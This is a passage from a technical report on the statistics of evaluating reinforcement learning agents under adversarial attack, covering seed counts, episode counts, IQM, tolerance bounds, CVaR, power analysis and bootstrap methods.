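To find out how much published results depend on luck, Agarwal and colleagues used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent learns from only two to three hours of play. They trained every algorithm in their study 100 times on each game, whereas most earlier papers had used three or five runs. Each run's score was its average over 100 test episodes. Including some extra runs for checking, this took 18,200 training runs and roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days on a graphics card. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and calculated the median that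 a paper with that many runs would have published.

The medians varied so much that several published ones were far above or below the average expected from the same number of runs. The algorithm DER may well be better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published median. Estimating the median precisely took 50 to 100 runs per game. When Agarwal and colleagues artificially raised one set of scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to detect the improvement reliably using the median, and 100 runs when they raised the scores by 10%. They needed far fewer runs using the IQM.

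Another ranking depended on the scoring rule. The paper on the CURL algorithm reported the best of ten evaluations made during training. Under the same rule, DER scored far above CURL's published result, and the 100 runs strongly suggest that DER is the better algorithm.

The choice of summary statistic can also change a ranking even when there is plenty of data. On a longer Atari benchmark, the algorithms ranked differently by median than by interquartile mean (IQM). *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that which algorithm appears best depends on the metric.

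This is strong evidence that comparisons based on a few runs can mislead. However, none of the runs in the Atari study involved an attack, and attack rewards may vary more or less between seeds than natural rewards do, so the study's run counts don't carry over directly to them (own inference).

### The spread of individual policies

For *Let's Play Again*, Clary and colleagues trained three algorithms with ten seeds each on five Atari games and then had every policy play 100 games. Often, no average described the distribution of scores well. On Q\*bert, individual policies trained with one of the algorithms had two clusters of scores, and the overall mean of 2,425 was among the least common scores. On Space Invaders, the combined scores of all ten policies formed two clusters. On Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level, yet the mean and standard error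 of 209.3 ± 3.2 make the result look precise. If that standard error covers all 1,000 games, the standard deviation is about 101 (own calculation).

Clary and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the distribution of scores for a few seeds. This takes little extra compute, because it requires more test episodes but no more training. Separate distributions for SA-PPOL(MR)'s five policies would also show which of the patterns described earlier explains its lower performance (own inference).

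In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 policies to study how training runs differ. They used DQN, a standard algorithm, on a small control problem called Mountain Car. The mean score was about −425, but a typical policy scored about −450 and a minority about −250.

Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals to describe such a spread. A tolerance interval contains a stated share of individual policies, such as 90%, with a stated confidence. As runs are added, it approaches the true range of that share of policies, rather than shrinking towards zero width like a confidence interval for the mean. Someone who plans to train and deploy one policy needs to know the range of policies more than the exact mean (own inference).

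### Intervals that miss the mean

Confidence intervals can also miss the true value. Patterson and colleagues used several standard methods to calculate intervals for the mean from ten DQN runs on the PuddleWorld task. Four of the intervals missed the true mean, estimated from 250 runs, and all four were too optimistic.

The cause was that about 5% of DQN runs on this task perform very badly, so ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of them. The bootstrap can't correct for this, because resampling ten good runs produces only good runs. Formulas based on the standard deviation fail too, because ten similar runs have a small standard deviation. One interval that assumes very little about the shape of the distribution did contain the true mean, but it was so wide that it needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

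Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example. That seems optimistic, because if 5% of runs fail, a set of 20 runs will include no failures 36% of the time, and a set of 30 will include none 21% of the time (own calculation).

Similarly, on two tasks in Tomilin and colleagues' safety benchmark, the first three runs happened to agree and gave a narrow interval, which the next 17 runs contradicted. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that someone who trains DQN three times on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, will most likely see no unstable runs and report the mean of the successful ones.

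### Two collapsed policies out of eight

The two views differ on collapsed policies. Suppose a method produces eight policies that each earn either 3,000 or 0 under attack. The table shows how the usual summaries change as the number of collapsed policies rises (own calculation).

| Collapsed policies | Mean | Median | IQM | 95% bootstrap interval for the IQM | Average of the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
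| 0 of 8 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 to 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 of 8 | 2,625 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,250 to 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 of 8 | 2,250 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 750 to 3,000 | 0 |
| 3 of 8 | 1,875 | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0 to 3,000 | 0 |
| 4 of 8 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 to 3,000 | 0 |

With two of eight policies collapsed, the IQM is the same as with none, because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores. The median is unchanged even with three collapsed. A paper that reports only the IQM therefore leaves out the collapsed policies without stating an exclusion rule. If a method collapses on one seed in five, the IQM of eight policies is still the full 3,000 about 80% of the time (own calculation).

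A reader who sees an IQM of 3,000 with an interval from 750 to 3,000 can tell that some runs went badly wrong. But the interval shows this only if at least one collapsed policy is in the sample. A method that collapses on 10% of seeds will produce eight good policies from eight seeds 43% of the time, and the interval then has zero width, as in the table's first row (own calculation).

Patterson and colleagues object to the IQM because, they argue, discarding failed runs hides the algorithm's shortcomings. They saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. On Lunar Lander some policies flew off into the distance, and in a task with a cliff a few learned to jump over the edge immediately. They accept the IQM for collections of tasks, where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible, and report that the researchers who proposed it gave this as its original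 purpose.

An IQM can also hide collapsed policies when tasks are pooled. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, each method has 30 policies, five for each of six pairs of robot and task. After rescaling, an IQM over all 30 would discard the seven lowest and the seven highest. If a method collapsed once on every task (six policies), or on every seed of one task (five policies), the IQM would exclude all the collapsed policies (own calculation).

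With very few runs, the result depends on how one defines the middle half. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes two versions. The first keeps or drops whole runs and uses the plain mean when there are fewer than four. The second gives partial weight to runs at the edges of the middle half. In the invented data from the start of this report, the three policies of method B earn 90, 80 and 4 under MAD, and those of method A earn 70, 65 and 60. A scores 65 under both versions, but B scores 58 under the first and 69 under the second, so A ranks higher under the first and B under the second (own calculation).

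### Profiles and other remedies

Agarwal and colleagues didn't intend the IQM to stand alone. They recommend publishing every run's score and drawing a performance profile, which is a curve showing the share of runs that score above each possible threshold τ:

*F*(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (total number of runs).

This formula applies when every task has the same number of runs. The median is the score at which the curve crosses 50%, and one extreme run can move the curve at any point by at most that run's share of the total. For the eight policies, two of which collapsed, the curve drops to 75% at a score of 0 and stays there until 3,000, which makes the collapsed quarter easy to see.

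A profile works equally well for cost. The earlier table for SA-PPOL(MR) listed the number of policies within the cost limit, which is the value of such a profile at a single threshold. If the table by Liu and colleagues had included this number beside each mean, readers could have seen how many policies satisfied the constraint (own inference).

Agarwal and colleagues suggest further summaries that include the low scores. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target. With a target of 3,000, it is 0 for eight good policies and 750 when two of them have collapsed (own calculation). They also suggest the mean of the bottom 25% of runs, intended as a measure of progress on the hardest tasks. The last column of the table above applies this measure to the policies of a single task.

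Agarwal and colleagues' probability of improvement is less suited to robustness. It estimates how likely a run of method X is to beat a run of method Y on the same task, by comparing every run of X with every run of Y and counting ties as half a win. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, they found that many claimed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%, and one had 40% to 50%. As they acknowledge, the measure ignores the size of the difference. In the invented data, B beats A in six of nine comparisons, or 67%, although one of B's three policies has collapsed and B has the lower mean (own calculation). A method that wins slightly on most seeds and fails completely on the rest will therefore score well.

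### A bound on policies not yet trained

A tolerance interval applies to policies that nobody has trained yet. In a robustness study, usually only the bad end of the interval matters, and a one-sided bound is easy to calculate.

Suppose a method has produced *n* policies, and consider the score that 90% of all its possible policies would reach. If at least one of the *n* policies falls at or below that score, then the worst of the *n* is a valid lower bound for at least 90% of all policies. The bound fails only if all *n* happen to come from the better 90%, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ. The confidence in the bound is therefore

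1 − 0.9ⁿ.

With five policies, this is 1 − 0.59, or 41%. Reaching 95% takes 29 policies. If the confidence is instead fixed at 95%, the share of policies that the worst result covers is the *n*-th root of 0.05 (own calculation).

| Policies trained | Confidence that the worst one bounds 90% of all policies | Share bounded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 37% |
| 5 | 41% | 55% |
| 10 | 65% | 74% |
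| 21 | 89% | 87% |
| 29 | 95% | 90% |

The same reasoning works for cost, with the highest cost in place of the lowest reward. If all five policies of a safe method stay within the cost limit under attack, the experiment supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 55% of the method's policies would do so, which is much weaker than the claim that the method is safe under attack. The 2020 box plots by Zhang and colleagues show the lowest reward among at least 15 PPO policies, so readers can already infer, with 95% confidence, that at least 82% of such policies would earn at least that reward (own calculation). The calculation assumes independent seeds and enough test episodes to measure each policy accurately.

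Patterson and colleagues describe a two-sided version. It uses the binomial distribution to work out how many of the *n* results should lie outside the middle 90% of policies, then cuts half that number from each end. Their example uses 50 runs. With five runs there is nothing to cut, so the procedure returns the full range from worst to best. That range has only an 8% probability of containing 90% of all policies (own calculation), so it is not a 95% tolerance interval.

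A bound for 90% of policies also leaves open how bad the other 10% are.

### Averages of the worst results

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) describes that end of the distribution. It is the average of the worst results, where the researcher chooses how large a fraction counts as worst. For a cost *L*, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the definition

CVaR = average of *L* over the cases where *L* ≥ *q*,

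where *q* is a high percentile of the costs, such as the 95th. The textbook recommends reporting such a figure, along with the worst case, for any task where safety is critical.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) measures the worst results among policies separately from the worst results among episodes. Its "risk across runs" is the CVaR of final performance across all training runs, and its "risk across fixed-policy rollouts" is the CVaR of performance across repeated test episodes of one finished policy. It also measures the spread of the middle half of the runs. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the best on these reliability measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses these measures for agents that defend computer networks, and includes CVaR because measures based on the middle half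 leave out the extremes.

The three possible patterns behind SA-PPOL(MR)'s cost of 25.72 show how much the choice matters (own calculation).

| Possible pattern | IQM over 250 episodes | IQM over five policies (middle three) | Cost of the worst fifth of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy fails in every episode | 0 | 0 | 128.6 |
| Two policies fail in half their episodes | 0 | 21.4 | 64.3 |
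| Every policy fails in one episode of five | 0 | 25.7 | 25.7 |

The IQM of the cost over all episodes would be zero in every case, since the violations all fall in the highest-cost fifth of episodes. This is seriously misleading for a method that breaks a safety limit in 20% of its episodes. The IQM over policies reveals the problem in two of the three patterns. The cost of the worst fifth of policies is far above the limit of 5 in all three, and it also distinguishes one dangerous policy from five mildly unsafe ones.

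Lower-tail averages are hard to estimate from few runs. With five policies, the worst fifth is a single policy. Suppose again that a method's policies earn 3,000 except for the 10% that collapse and earn 0. The true average of the worst quarter is then 1,800, but in 43% of experiments with eight policies, none collapses and the measured average is 3,000 (own calculation). A tail average can reveal failures that occurred, but a high one from a handful of seeds is weak evidence that failures are rare.

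### The IQM in recent robustness papers

Several recent papers use the IQM for attacked or altered environments, but they differ in what they trim. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests defences on simulated robots and reports the IQM and standard deviation of episode rewards. For each method and environment, it selects agents by their natural reward, attacks them, and reports the one that performs best under attack. The IQM therefore trims episodes of a single policy, so it can't reduce the influence of unusual seeds, and the published result is still that of a best run (own inference). The selection is partly due to computing time, because attackers must be trained separately for each policy, and attacking only the reported agents took about 33,000 processor-hours.

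An IQM reported with an ordinary standard deviation is also hard to read, because the standard deviation includes the episodes that the IQM leaves out. Andam and colleagues reported a Walker2d result in this form in 2026, 803 ± 1,691. If 68% of episodes scored 300 and the other 32% scored 3,900, the result would be similar, at 804 ± 1,679, but the mean would be 1,452 (own calculation). Readers who mistake 803 for the mean may think the policy is much weaker on average than it is, and they can't see that it sometimes walks well.

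Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, use the IQM in a way closer to its original purpose. They altered Atari games in ways that should not make them harder for people, such as stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game, and tested existing agents on about 30 such variations of 17 games. They ran three trained policies per algorithm for 30 test episodes each and pooled the rescaled scores across games. The IQM fell for every algorithm, but for one, IMPALA, it stayed above the human level even on the altered games. In a separate game-by-game comparison, however, IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 variations. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only the IQM would think IMPALA far more robust than it is (own inference).

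A paper's reason for choosing the IQM can be a sign that the IQM hides failed runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which deals with badly specified rewards rather than attacks, trains nine seeds, discards the two best and two worst, and averages the rest. It prefers the IQM because the scores in several of its settings are heavy-tailed or fall into two groups. If one of those groups consists of failed runs, the IQM may exclude most or all of them, and the nine individual scores would be more informative (own inference).

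In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) object that earlier proposals, including the IQM and CVaR, don't assume that conditions change during testing. Their example is three agents with the same average reward, one of which starts highest and ends lowest as conditions worsen. A profile of all the episodes would also hide this change, because it ignores their order (own inference). Fujimoto and colleagues suggest running the same policies with and without an attack that starts partway through the test, using ten seeds by default, and plotting the difference between the two over the episodes. When the experimenter can't control when the attack happens, they recommend forecasting each agent's rewards with 99% prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain future rewards.

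## How many seeds and how many episodes

A team with a fixed amount of computing time can train more policies or test each one for longer. The two choices reduce different kinds of error, and a short derivation gives the size of each.

### The variance of a method's average

Suppose a method produces S policies, each from its own training seed, and each policy plays E test episodes. The score in one episode is the sum of three parts:

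score = μ + b + w.

Here μ is the method's true mean over all the seeds it might use. The term b is how far this policy's mean lies above or below μ, and it varies between policies with standard deviation σ_b. The term w is how far the single episode's result lies above or below that policy's mean, and it varies between episodes of the same policy with standard deviation σ_w.

Averaging E episodes of one policy divides the variance of the luck by E but leaves b unchanged, since b is the same in every episode. The policy's average therefore has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/E. Averaging S independent policies divides that whole quantity by S:

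variance of the method's mean = σ_b²/S + σ_w²/(SE).

Extra episodes shrink only the part that contains σ_w. The table shows the effect for σ_b = 20 and σ_w = 10 (own calculation).

| Seeds | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 80.4 | 8.97 |
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 80.04 | 8.95 |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 40.4 | 6.36 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 8.4 | 2.90 |
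| 250 | 1 | 250 | 2.0 | 1.41 |

Running ten times as many episodes per policy lowers the standard error from 8.97 to 8.95. Doubling the number of seeds lowers it from 8.97 to 6.36, even with half as many episodes per policy.

The last row also shows why 250 episodes from five policies should not be treated as independent. Doing so gives a standard error of 1.41, which is the pooled standard deviation (√500, or 22.4) divided by √250. That would be correct for 250 separately trained policies, but for five policies the standard error is 8.97. A "95%" interval based on 1.41 would contain the true mean only about a quarter of the time, and comparing two identical methods this way would produce a significant difference about three times in four (own calculation).

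An easy way to avoid this mistake is to average each policy's episodes first, then treat the S averages as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √S is the right standard error, because the averages already include both kinds of variation.

The number of episodes matters more when policies perform similarly and results vary widely from episode to episode. Seeds and episodes contribute equally to the variance when E = σ_w²/σ_b², so with 50 episodes, seeds contribute more unless the standard deviation within policies is over seven times that between them. Success rates can come closer to that point than rewards do. Ahmed measured the worst-case success rates of the three fine-tuned policies over 30 episodes each with four agents, and they averaged 77.5%. Chance alone would give each rate a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points if the four agents succeed or fail independently,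 and 7.6 points if they always succeed or fail together. The standard deviation across the three policies is 6.0 points, so much of the apparent difference between seeds could be chance variation between episodes (own calculation). A few hundred more episodes per policy would be worthwhile here.

### What each count supports

Patterson and colleagues compare a trained agent to one laboratory rat and a method with fixed settings to a subspecies of rat. Running one rat through a maze many times describes that rat well, but a claim about the subspecies needs many rats. Similarly, running many episodes can support a claim about one policy, but a claim about the method needs many seeds.

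Both kinds of claim can be useful. A company that has already chosen a policy to put into a robot mostly needs to know about that policy, so it should focus on running more episodes, whereas a paper that recommends a training method needs multiple seeds.

Even for a single policy, 50 episodes give only a loose upper limit on the rate of safety violations. If the chance of a violation per episode is p, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent episodes is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 5.8%, so such a result can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a violation in about one episode of 17. With no violations in n episodes, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 6% here. One violation in 50 episodes raises the limit to 9.1% (own calculation).

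Suppose five policies each complete 50 episodes without a violation. Applying the approximation to all 250 episodes gives a violation rate below 1.2%, but this bound is valid only if all the method's policies have the same violation rate. If the method produces some good policies and some bad ones, the bound for five policies given earlier applies, and up to 45% of the method's policies could still be bad.

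### Failures that ordinary testing misses

Some failures are so rare that 50 episodes, or even 50,000, are unlikely to reveal them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) studied two such cases in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, both without an attacker altering the observations. In one, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing from a range of starting poses, and any fall counted as a catastrophic failure. In the other, a simulated car had to complete randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall.

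The median of five trained humanoid agents fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and the median of five trained driving agents crashed about once in 1,000. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent used in training, to have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once. A standard test of 50 episodes would catch a fall about once in 2,200 attempts (own calculation).

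Random testing also failed to identify the most reliable policy. The researchers tested 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at different points in training. Of these, 36 never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The latest version wasn't a safe choice either, because reliability didn't improve steadily during training.

Their alternative was to choose starting conditions that were likely to cause failure. An agent fails often early in training, so the researchers used the training records to train a second network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting condition. To search for a humanoid failure, they drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid and from about 1,000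 to 5 for driving.

Searching for failures doesn't measure how common they are, because the search favours hard starts. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues ran risky starts more often than they would naturally occur and gave each result a correspondingly smaller weight. They needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

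The method depends on the final policy failing in ways related to how its weaker predecessors failed, so it could miss a failure that first appears late in training. The researchers suggest also running ordinary random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The same idea should work for attacked policies if the attack is held fixed while the network selects the starts (own inference), but their experiments didn't include this.

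### Choosing the number of seeds in advance

Before the main experiment, researchers can use power analysis to calculate how many seeds they need to compare methods. *How Many Random Seeds?* explains power analysis in terms of two errors. A false positive is a claim that two methods differ when they don't, and researchers usually set its probability, α, at 5%. A false negative is a failure to detect a real difference, and its probability is β. The power of a test is 1 − β, and a common target is 80%.

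With α fixed, β depends on the number of seeds, the spread between policies and the effect size, which here means the true difference between the two methods' means. The recommended test is Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads. With N seeds per method and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it calculates

t = (difference between the means) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N)

and reports a difference if t exceeds a threshold. A larger effect or more seeds make t larger. For 80% power and a two-sided test (one that looks for a difference in either direction), the number of seeds per method is roughly

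N ≈ 7.9 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (effect size)².

This is a standard approximation, and with few seeds the exact number needed is one or two higher. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of seeds needed, because the effect size is squared.

*How Many Random Seeds?* compares two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah. One adds exploration noise to its actions, and the other adds it to the network's parameters. A pilot study with five seeds each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference of 1,382 was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1), but a bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero. If the true difference were 1,382, Welch's test would miss it 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% of the time with ten. In a follow-up with ten seeds per version, both methods detected a difference.

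Those two percentages assume a one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage of the second version. Under the same formula, a two-sided test would miss the difference 68% of the time with five seeds and 31% with ten, and would need 13 seeds to bring that rate below 20% (own calculation). A team that doesn't know in advance which method is better should plan on 13 seeds.

The table applies the same reasoning to the earlier example, with σ_b = 20, σ_w = 10 and 50 episodes per policy. Its values are this report's own calculations and assume that scores are roughly bell-shaped.

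| True difference between the methods | Seeds per method for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 40 | 6 |
| 20 | 17 |
| 10 | About 64 |

With 500 episodes per policy instead of 50, the answers barely change.

If some policies collapse, how often they collapse may matter more than average performance. If one method collapses on 10% of seeds and another on 30%, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 62 seeds per method (own calculation). Few robustness studies could show that one defence collapses less often than another unless the gap were very large.

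### Why the calculated number is often too low

A team has to estimate the standard deviations from its pilot study, and five runs are too few to do this well. For bell-shaped scores, *How Many Random Seeds?* finds that the estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. About one five-run pilot in six would give an estimate at least that low (own calculation). To detect a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, a team needs 17 seeds, but with an estimate 40% too low it would calculate that seven were enough. The paper recommends at least 20 runs in the pilot and more seeds in the main study than the calculation requires. Many teams will find it hard to do 20 pilot runs. They could instead use published scores for individual seeds, where these exist (own inference).

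A pilot can also understate the spread if it cuts episodes short. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per episode. The shorter limits capped how badly a failed run could score, so the average looked better and the runs looked more alike.

Testing many differences requires even more seeds. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The usual correction divides α by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, this nearly doubles the number of seeds needed for 80% power (own calculation).

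### How the tests behave with few seeds

Tests can also produce false positives more often than their significance level implies. *How Many Random Seeds?* compared two groups of five seeds, both run with the same DDPG code and settings. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap also indicated a difference.

One such result could be bad luck, so the researchers measured how often it happens. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, drew two groups at random, tested for a difference, and repeated this many times for each group size. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, every significant result was a false positive. With five seeds per group, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate, while Welch's test gave them slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap does worse because a handful of runs rarely contains the full range of possible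 scores. Welch's test compensates by requiring a larger t value for significance when there are few seeds.

The paper therefore recommends Welch's test and advises against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 seeds. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap by default because it assumes little about the shape of the scores, and use t-based intervals only if the scores look roughly bell-shaped. Five seeds are too few to check the shape, so Welch's test is the better choice there because it at least widens its interval for a small sample. With 20 or more seeds, the bootstrap is better if the scores are skewed (own inference).

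### Resampling seeds first and episodes second

The bootstrap in *How Many Random Seeds?* resamples one number per seed. Robustness data also contain many episodes for each policy, and a bootstrap can respect that structure by resampling in two stages:

1. Draw S policies at random from the S trained policies, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. For each policy drawn, draw E episodes at random from that policy's own episodes, again with replacement.

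The remaining steps are the same as in the ordinary bootstrap. The order of the two stages matters because episodes from one policy share its strengths and faults. In the running example with five seeds and 50 episodes, resampling all 250 episodes from a single pool gives a standard error of about 1.3. The two-stage version gives about 8.0, roughly 10% below the true 8.97, because five policies tend to understate the spread of all possible policies. The second stage adds only about 0.02, since each policy's average already includes the chance variation in its episodes (own calculation). A claim about one finished policy needs only the second stage, applied to that policy's episodes.

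With three seeds, a 95% percentile bootstrap interval is too narrow. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three policies with replacement, and one of them draws the worst policy three times. Its probability is 3.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the interval is about the worst policy's score. The upper end is about the best policy's score for the same reason. If scores are distributed symmetrically, the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time (own calculation).

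A bootstrap can also resample the wrong unit. Ahmed tested two defences under 21 attack settings and resampled those settings 10,000 times. One defence outperformed the other by an average of 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.9. That interval describes how the average gain might change with a different selection of similar attack settings and the same trained networks. It doesn't cover variation between training seeds, and one of the defences had only a single seed. The 21 settings also aren't independent, since ten of them are two attacks, each repeated at five strengths (own inference).

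### Pairing policies and starting states

Experimenters can reduce noise without running more episodes by comparing policies under matched conditions. The simplest way is to give every policy the same starting states. Ahmed did this by fixing the random seed of each test episode, so that all defences faced identical grids. When two policies play the same episode, an easy or difficult start affects both, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between their scores.

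Shared starts can make the comparison of two particular policies much more precise. With σ_w = 10, 50 episodes per policy and a correlation of 0.8 between the two policies' scores on shared starts, they reduce the standard error of the difference from 2.0 to 0.89. Achieving the same reduction without them would take five times as many episodes. For two methods with five seeds each, the standard error falls only from 12.68 to 12.66, because nearly all of it comes from differences between seeds (own calculation).

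Sharing starts across policies has a small drawback, because if the starts happen to be easy, every policy scores higher and training more seeds doesn't average out that error. Two policies' scores may also be only weakly correlated if the policies soon drive their robots into quite different situations.

Pairing policies can reduce the standard error much more. It is most useful for measuring the effect of an attack, because the same policy can play with and without it. Suppose rewards vary across policies with a standard deviation of 20 in both conditions, and the correlation between a policy's natural reward and its attack reward is 0.9. With five policies, comparing the two conditions as if they involved different policies gives the average fall in reward a standard error of 12.6. Calculating the fall for each policy and then averaging reduces the standard error to 4.0 (own calculation,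 ignoring random variation between episodes).

Runs from two training methods usually can't be paired this way, but fine-tuning runs can. A team could take five independently trained policies and fine-tune each one with both defences. The five differences would show what the defences add, with most of the variation between starting policies removed. Ahmed's three fine-tuning runs all began from one saved policy, so they can't show whether the gain would hold for a different starting policy.

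Pairing reduces ten independent scores to five differences, which raises the t-test's threshold for significance. With five pairs, pairing narrows the confidence interval only if the correlation between paired scores exceeds about 0.3 (own calculation).

### Seed counts in recent papers

Research on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, a neighbouring field, gives some idea of how often researchers examine variation between runs. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as defending networks and detecting intrusions. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. They found neither multiple training runs nor any analysis of variance in 38 papers (58%). Six papers partially addressed this, and 22 had both.

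These papers were relatively prominent, because the review included only papers that appeared in a leading venue or had more than ten citations a year. When the evidence was ambiguous, the reviewers chose the milder verdict. But the review excluded studies of attacks on reinforcement learning agents, so its percentages don't directly describe the robustness literature.

In their review, McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 insufficient if scores are heavily skewed. An experiment in the review supports this stricter view. It compares two designs for an agent that looks for security flaws in web pages, with 20 runs each. The original design found 75.2% of the flaws (95% interval 59.4% to 90.9%), and the revised design found 85.3% (76.7%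 to 94.0%). McFadden and colleagues call the improvement significant, but a gap at least this large would arise about a quarter of the time if the designs were equally good. Detecting a true gap of ten points with 80% power would take more than 110 runs per design (own calculation from the reported intervals).

Robustness papers from 2026 often use very few seeds and many episodes. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) introduces a software library for testing attacks and defences, and reports results for 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. Each combination was run at five perturbation budgets, with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed, or 115,200 episodes in total. The example code loads one saved policy and then passes the three seeds to the test program, so the seeds appear to be for test episodes, not for training (own inference). If so, the whole benchmark covers six trained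 networks.

The benchmark supports only limited conclusions about algorithms. On the LunarLander landing task, the PPO agent's best average reward in training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for the DQN agent. With one policy of each kind, readers can't tell whether PPO is worse suited to the task or had an unlucky seed. Comparisons between attacks on the same policy are more reliable, especially since the library generates the episode seeds by a fixed rule, so every attack can be tested from the same starts.

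The last column below shows the standard error each design would have if σ_b were 20 and σ_w were 10 (own calculation). These values are useful only for comparing the designs, since the true spreads differ from paper to paper. Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark concerns safe agents, not attacks.

| Paper | Training seeds | Test episodes per policy in each setting | Standard error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
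| Mohan and colleagues, 2026 | Apparently 1 | 120 | 20.0 |
| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 50 | 20.0 |
| Ahmed, 2026 | 3, for fine-tuning only | 30 | 11.6 |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | 3 | 1,000 | 11.5 |
| Tomilin and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | 128 | 6.3 |

Andam and colleagues ran over 30 times as many episodes per policy as Ahmed, but both used three seeds, so their estimates of a method's performance are almost equally precise. The 1,000 episodes that Andam and colleagues ran do accurately measure how each attack affects each policy.

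### When training is expensive

Long training times, energy use and the need to leave time for stronger attacks are all good reasons to use few seeds. A learned adversary adds to the computation for every seed, because it has to be trained separately against each policy.

Few seeds are also enough when the effect is large. With five seeds per method, a two-sided test has 80% power to detect a difference of about twice the standard deviation between policies, and some differences in robustness are far larger. Under the MC attack on Car-Run, for example, Liu and colleagues' undefended agent had a cost of 184, compared with about 3 for one of the defended methods. It doesn't take 20 seeds to show that this defence helps, but five are usually too few to rank two defences whose averages are close.

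The variance formula can also help a team divide a limited budget. If training one policy costs T and one test episode costs t, the most precise mean for a given total cost comes from

E = (σ_w/σ_b) × √(T/t)

episodes per policy, with the rest of the budget going to seeds. For Car-Run, with about four hours of training per policy, up to two seconds per attacked episode and σ_w at half of σ_b, the best number is about 42 episodes, so the 50 that Liu and colleagues ran were close to ideal for estimating a mean (own calculation). Rare failures are a different matter. To measure the true failure rates of their 50 humanoid policies, Uesato and colleagues ran eight million test episodes, which took 231 days of processor time.

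Patterson and colleagues argue that researchers who lack the compute for enough runs should ask a question that suits their resources, because a flawed experiment isn't worth running just because they have the compute for it. A team with five week-long runs could compare two methods instead of seven, test its idea on a task that needs less compute, or restrict its claims to the policies it trained. It could also publish the score of every seed, so that later teams can add their own. Anyone who adds seeds should fix the final number in advance, because testing after each batch and stopping at the first significant result produces extra false positives. Testing five times in this way raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14% (a standard result).

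Limited compute is a much weaker reason for running few seeds when the task is small. Ahmed's fine-tuning took 50,000 simulation steps per seed, on an eight-by-eight grid and with a network of only two convolutional layers. Uesato and colleagues trained their humanoid agents for at least 250 million steps, about 5,000 times as many (own calculation).

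## Combining results across attacks

Robustness experiments usually test each policy against several attacks, and the results have to fit into one or two table columns. Most papers report the lowest reward over the attacks, and some report an average. When a method has several policies, the reported reward also depends on whether averaging over policies comes before or after picking the worst attack.

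### Why a stronger attack may lower the score

The lowest reward under any attack in a table is only an upper bound on the worst-case reward, and adding another attack can lower this bound or leave it unchanged.

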